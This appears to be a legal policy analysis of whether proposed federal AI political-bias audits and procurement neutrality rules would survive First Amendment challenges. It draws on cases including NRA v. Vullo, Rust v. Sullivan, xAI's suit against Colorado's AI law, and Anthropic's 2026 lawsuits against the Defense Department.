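*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) limits how the FTC could pressure AI developers. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by insurers that stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment, because officials may not suppress views they dislike by threatening private companies. By the same reasoning, an FTC official could not offer to drop an investigation into a chatbot's privacy practices if the developer made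 its answers about the president friendlier.

This protects companies from threats but doesn't make Title VIII unconstitutional. A developer would have to wait for a threat and then prove it. Officials can make a threat hard to prove by speaking privately, or by sending a demand for documents that cites the audit and asks for nothing else. A developer that wins might also get only a court order against the pressure, rather than damages. When the NRA's case returned to the appeals court, the judges held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

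### The White House framework

In its framework of 20 March, the White House asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers over content for partisan or ideological reasons. xAI's complaint against Colorado quotes the White House as warning that AI must not become "a vehicle for government to dictate right and wrong-think".

Read literally, the White House recommendation doesn't conflict with Title VIII, because an audit doesn't ban or alter a chatbot's answers and the report it compels isn't content for users. But the White House treats officials' influence over AI content as a danger, and Title VIII could help officials exert it. An agency would receive a yearly account of each high-risk system's political behaviour, which would show an official who wanted to apply pressure which companies to contact and what to complain about.

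Congress could add a sentence to Title VIII barring the FTC from using audits to demand changes to lawful answers, or from choosing audit targets by their viewpoint. The draft's children's safety title already has a similar rule about users' viewpoints. The new sentence would make the audits easier to defend in court, though a chatbot developer could still object to having to write the report.

### The lawsuit over Colorado's AI law

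xAI's case against Colorado raises many of the same arguments about a law with different political aims. Colorado's 2024 AI Act told developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by race, sex and other characteristics in decisions such as hiring and lending. It also required them to disclose how they managed the risk, and exempted efforts to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law would force it to abandon the truth for the state's views on racial justice.

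Some of its arguments would work well against section 801, and others would not:

| xAI's argument against Colorado | How it would fit section 801 |
|---|---|
| The law makes developers change their models | Poorly, since section 801 requires no changes |
| The diversity exemption favours one viewpoint | Poorly, since section 801 has no such exemption |
| Disclosures make developers take sides on what discrimination is | Well for chatbots, less well for counts from a hiring test |
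| Officials get to define the key terms | Well, since the FTC decides what is high-risk |
| The state could test models itself | Well for public chatbots, poorly for private hiring software |
| A state may not regulate business in other states | Not at all, since Congress regulates the whole country |

A conservative who wanted xAI to win every argument in its complaint would therefore have trouble defending Blackburn's audits. Likewise, a progressive who thinks Colorado can require a company to report on racial bias in its software would have trouble explaining why Congress can't require audits for political bias.

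The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities while allowing discrimination in favour of diversity (Justice Department, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its civil rights division, called it illegal to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The department's legal claim is about equal treatment, although her remark sounds like an objection about speech.

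The department may have left out the First Amendment for procedural reasons. According to the court record in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a federal statute gave the department an automatic right to join the case because xAI had made an equal protection claim. The department's silence about the First Amendment therefore doesn't show that it rejects xAI's free-speech arguments, but it does leave the department free to defend section 801 later without contradicting its own complaint. The department's equal protection argument wouldn't threaten the political audits, which don't require anyone to take race or sex into account.

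The court has not ruled on any of this. On 27 April, at the request of both sides, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until two weeks after the court rules on a request from xAI to block it. Colorado then replaced the law before it took effect. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that the original had already been replaced when the federal government singled it out in July. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the replacement is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

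The pause on enforcement also covers the replacement law. xAI doesn't have to file its request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The rules were still in draft on 26 October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce submitted objections and asked for at least another year to comply (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). xAI may also have to rewrite its complaint to fit the new law, and could drop some of its arguments before a judge considers them.

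The Ninth Circuit could rule first, in xAI's appeal over California's training-data law. Its decision would matter a great deal for section 801 because xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts.

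## Whether the purchasing limits would survive a First Amendment challenge

Title XVI has a better chance in court than the audits because it governs what the government buys. A federal agency can cancel its subscription to a newspaper, even though Congress could not order the paper to stop printing columns about diversity. A challenge to section 1601 as a whole would probably fail. A vendor would have a better case if agencies used the limits to change the models it sells to the public, or to punish it for its own opinions. No court appears to have ruled on the July 2025 order that section 1601 copies.

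### The government as buyer and speaker

The Supreme Court has long let the government choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private customer would. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), it turned away steel companies that objected to minimum wage requirements in federal supply contracts. An agency that wants a model to summarize regulations without political commentary can likewise argue that it is only specifying a product.

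Under the government speech doctrine, the government can also choose its own message, because the First Amendment limits what officials do to other people's speech, not what the government itself says. A health department can pay for advertisements against smoking without paying for any in favour of it. If a Labor Department employee uses a model to draft a safety manual, the published manual is the department's speech, and the department may decide not to promote DEI in it.

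*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) applied similar reasoning to private groups that take public money. Federal rules barred family planning clinics from discussing abortion as an option or referring patients for abortions within government-funded projects. A five-to-four majority upheld the rules, reasoning that the government may fund one activity and not another without discriminating by viewpoint, and that the clinics could still offer abortion counselling in separate projects with other money. Later decisions have explained *Rust* as a case about government speech.

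The doctrine doesn't cover everything the government pays for. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a rule that stopped federally funded lawyers for the poor from challenging welfare laws, because the lawyers speak for their clients. If the Labor Department bought an AI assistant to help unemployed people write cover letters, the letters would be the applicants' own speech. The department would then have trouble defending a rule that kept the assistant from mentioning an applicant's work on a diversity programme. Most agency uses are internal and don't raise this problem.

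### Conditions that reach outside the contract

The main limit on the government's freedom as a buyer is the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. Under it, the government may not use a benefit or contract to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it never had to offer either.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned grants to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress required each group to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared alienating the sex workers they were trying to help and having to censor their privately funded work. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define a government programme from conditions that use its money to control speech outside the programme. The clinics in *Rust* could say what they liked elsewhere,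 but an organization can't oppose prostitution in its funded work and stay neutral everywhere else. Roberts admitted the line was hard to draw, because the government can always define its programme to include the condition.

*FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984) may be closer to the situation of an AI company with a single model. Congress had barred public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials. A station that got only 1% of its income from the grants still couldn't use private money for an editorial, because it had no way to separate its activities by source of funding. The Court struck down the ban but suggested that Congress could let stations editorialize through separately funded affiliates.

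### Whether section 1601 reaches the model sold to everyone

The text published by Senator Blackburn's office supports two readings. Subsection (b)(2) lets an agency buy only a model "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests that an official should examine how the vendor built it. The contract term in subsection (d)(1)(A) requires only that "the procured large language model comply", which points to the delivered model instead. If a vendor sells the same underlying model to the public, the first reading could make the public product follow the principles too.

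Suppose a vendor's public chatbot recommends diversity programmes whenever someone asks for management advice, but the vendor offers agencies a version with a different system prompt that answers without recommending them. If agencies accept that version, a First Amendment challenge would probably fail, because the vendor would be in much the same position as the clinics in *Rust*. It would supply what the government ordered and could still express its opinions in the product it sells to everyone else.

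Such arrangements already exist. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case brought by Anthropic, describes Claude Gov, a set of models the company has supplied to national security users since March 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model to the agency's work.

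Suppose a small company has only one model, with a slant that comes from training and that a new system prompt doesn't remove. To win the contract, the company would have to retrain the model, which would also change the answers its private customers get about diversity. The company would compare itself to the radio station with the 1% grant.

The administration could reasonably reply that Section 1601 doesn't stop the company from selling its original model to anyone else, and that the company can decline to bid. Even if the company can't afford a second version, the expense is an ordinary cost of selling to a demanding customer, and the clinics in *Rust* also had to pay for separate premises and records.

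That reply depends on agencies accepting a second version. If an official rejected that version because the company built the original on the wrong principles, the company could not keep both its opinions and the contract, which is the problem the Court identified in *Alliance for Open Society*. An official could plausibly do this, since the clause the General Services Administration proposed in June 2026 extended to training data and fine-tuning.

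A court would probably adopt the narrower reading, because judges prefer interpretations that avoid constitutional problems. The draft's allowance for technical limitations and different approaches also supports that reading. OMB could remove most of the risk by adding one sentence to its guidance stating that a vendor complies if the version it delivers to the government complies, whatever it sells to others.

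### The DEI example and the disclosure route

A law that applied principle (F), with DEI as its only example of a dogma, to private chatbots would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The choice of example matters less in a purchasing rule. The administration can argue that public servants of all political views will use these models, and that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for one that introduces an ideology unprompted. Under *Rust*, declining to pay for a viewpoint is not the same as suppressing it. This defence is persuasive for a tool that agencies use in their own work.

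*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) would also help the administration. Congress had told the endowment to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants to artists. The Supreme Court upheld the instruction 8–1, reasoning that vague criteria do less constitutional harm when the government is handing out money than when it is punishing people. But the Court warned that it would view the case differently if officials used such criteria to penalize disfavoured views.

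A vendor would therefore need evidence of how agencies applied the rule. Suppose an agency rejected a model with a hidden instruction to promote diversity but kept buying one with a hidden instruction to disparage it. The rejected vendor could argue that "ideological dogma" meant only left-wing dogma, and the wording of principle (F) would support that argument. A court that agreed would not have to strike down all of section 1601, because section 1702 keeps the rest of the Act in force if a court invalidates one provision or application. The principle might therefore survive without its example.

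Whether the disclosure route solves the problem depends on which of its two readings applies. On the generous reading, disclosure is enough, so a vendor could keep a model that favours DEI and still win the contract, even if it had only one model to sell. Because the government would be asking for information about a product it was considering, as buyers often do, most of the First Amendment objection would no longer apply.

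On the stricter reading, an official could refuse to buy a model because of the disclosed judgements. Disclosure would then strengthen the First Amendment objection, because the file would show which opinion led the official to reject the model. OMB would have to choose between these readings in its guidance, and the generous one is much safer in court.

### Vendors punished for their own opinions

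Officials can use even a valid purchasing rule as a pretext for punishing a contractor's speech. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County in Kansas and often criticized the county's commissioners, who then ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects government contractors from retaliation for their speech, much as it protects public employees.

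To claim this protection, a contractor has to show that its speech on a matter of public concern was a substantial reason for the decision to end the contract. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its needs as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers a company that is only bidding for work.

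Suppose a vendor's model does as well as its competitors' in an agency's bias tests. The vendor's chief executive then criticizes the president on television, and a week later the agency finds that the model promotes a dogma. The vendor would have a strong claim under *Umbehr*, but a weak one if the model had failed the tests before the interview.

### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Defense Department

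Two courts reached opposite conclusions in a dispute of this kind in 2026. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. Chief executive Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

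The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems. He relied on two statutes, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could hear a challenge under one of them, so Anthropic sued there and in California.

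In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She accepted that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but pointed out that it had worked with Anthropic under similar restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. The memo behind the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the designation, the memo's author emailed Amodei about a possible deal and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

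Lin also declined to use the balancing test from *Umbehr*, which gives the government extra leeway as a buyer. In her view, a ban on all federal work and a boycott by private contractors went far beyond a buyer's decision to end a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported regulation of AI. He relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department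 kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only after the talks failed. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but gave little weight to Hegseth's remarks about "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented without reaching the First Amendment. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, she thought the statute covered only subversive and deceptive acts.

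The two courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different orders, but they also read Hegseth's announcement differently. The sequence of events Katsas describes is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone didn't provoke the department. But it doesn't explain why the government went so far beyond choosing another supplier, and Lin is more convincing on that point. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had drawn a similar distinction in March, arguing that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishment for speech, but that the remarks about a "woke" company came close to admitting a forbidden motive.

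Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling in California. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban.

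### What the Anthropic rulings mean for section 1601

Neither court decided whether the government may demand a politically neutral model. Anthropic's dispute was about how the military could use Claude, whereas section 1601 concerns a model's output. Anthropic argued that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, but Lin did not need to rule on that.

Under Katsas's reasoning, an agency that dropped a vendor for refusing a neutrality clause could say it objected to the refusal and not to the vendor's opinions. But that wouldn't show the clause itself was lawful. The groups in *Alliance for Open Society* also objected to a condition in a funding agreement, and the Supreme Court struck the condition down.

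Lin's reasoning would help a vendor if officials went beyond the contract. Section 1601 lets an agency refuse to buy a model, end a contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning, but it doesn't authorize a president to announce that a company is "woke" and tell every contractor to avoid it.

The rulings also bear on how much proof an agency would need. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). An agency could reasonably make a similar point about political bias, arguing that it has to trust the vendor because no test can cover every answer a model might give. But Lin refused to accept distrust that rested mainly on a company's public criticism of the government, so an agency would be wise to base its decision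 on the model's answers.

A vendor that sells to the military risks more than losing a contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Henderson's warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The department might threaten a vendor that refused a neutrality clause with the same designation, though it would have to explain how a political slant endangered national security.

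### Who could sue

Section 1601(e) would stop a vendor from suing because an agency misapplied the seven principles, but probably not from bringing a First Amendment claim, because that right comes from the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though a statute gave the agency's director almost complete control over dismissals. The Court held that a law bars such claims only if Congress makes that intent very clear, and section 1601(e) doesn't mention the Constitution.

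The best-placed plaintiff would be a vendor that had lost a contract over its model's opinions and could show that it had offered a compliant version. A company that wanted to bid but would have to retrain its only model could also sue, probably by challenging OMB's guidance. Its case would be easier if an agency had already told it that offering a separate version would not be enough.

Either vendor would have to choose the right court. In an August 2025 emergency ruling on cancelled research grants, the Supreme Court indicated that disputes over the cancellations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, while challenges to the underlying policy can go to an ordinary federal court. The Court of Federal Claims can award money for a broken contract but generally can't hear free speech claims, so a vendor that wanted a First Amendment ruling would do better to challenge the guidance than to ask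 for its contract back.

A company that the government shut out entirely would have a further claim. Lin ruled that Anthropic had a right to be considered for federal work on the same terms as everyone else, and that the government had to give it notice and a hearing before taking that right away. Losing one contract wouldn't be enough to support such a claim, but a public finding of bias that barred a vendor from every agency might be.

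Members of the public would have much more trouble bringing a challenge. If a vendor made its public chatbot more cautious about race and sex to keep its federal contracts, users would get different answers without knowing why. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing to sue federal officials over the removal of their posts because they couldn't show that the officials, rather than the platforms, had caused it. A chatbot's users would face the same obstacle, and the vendor that could prove the connection might not want to sue the government, its own customer.
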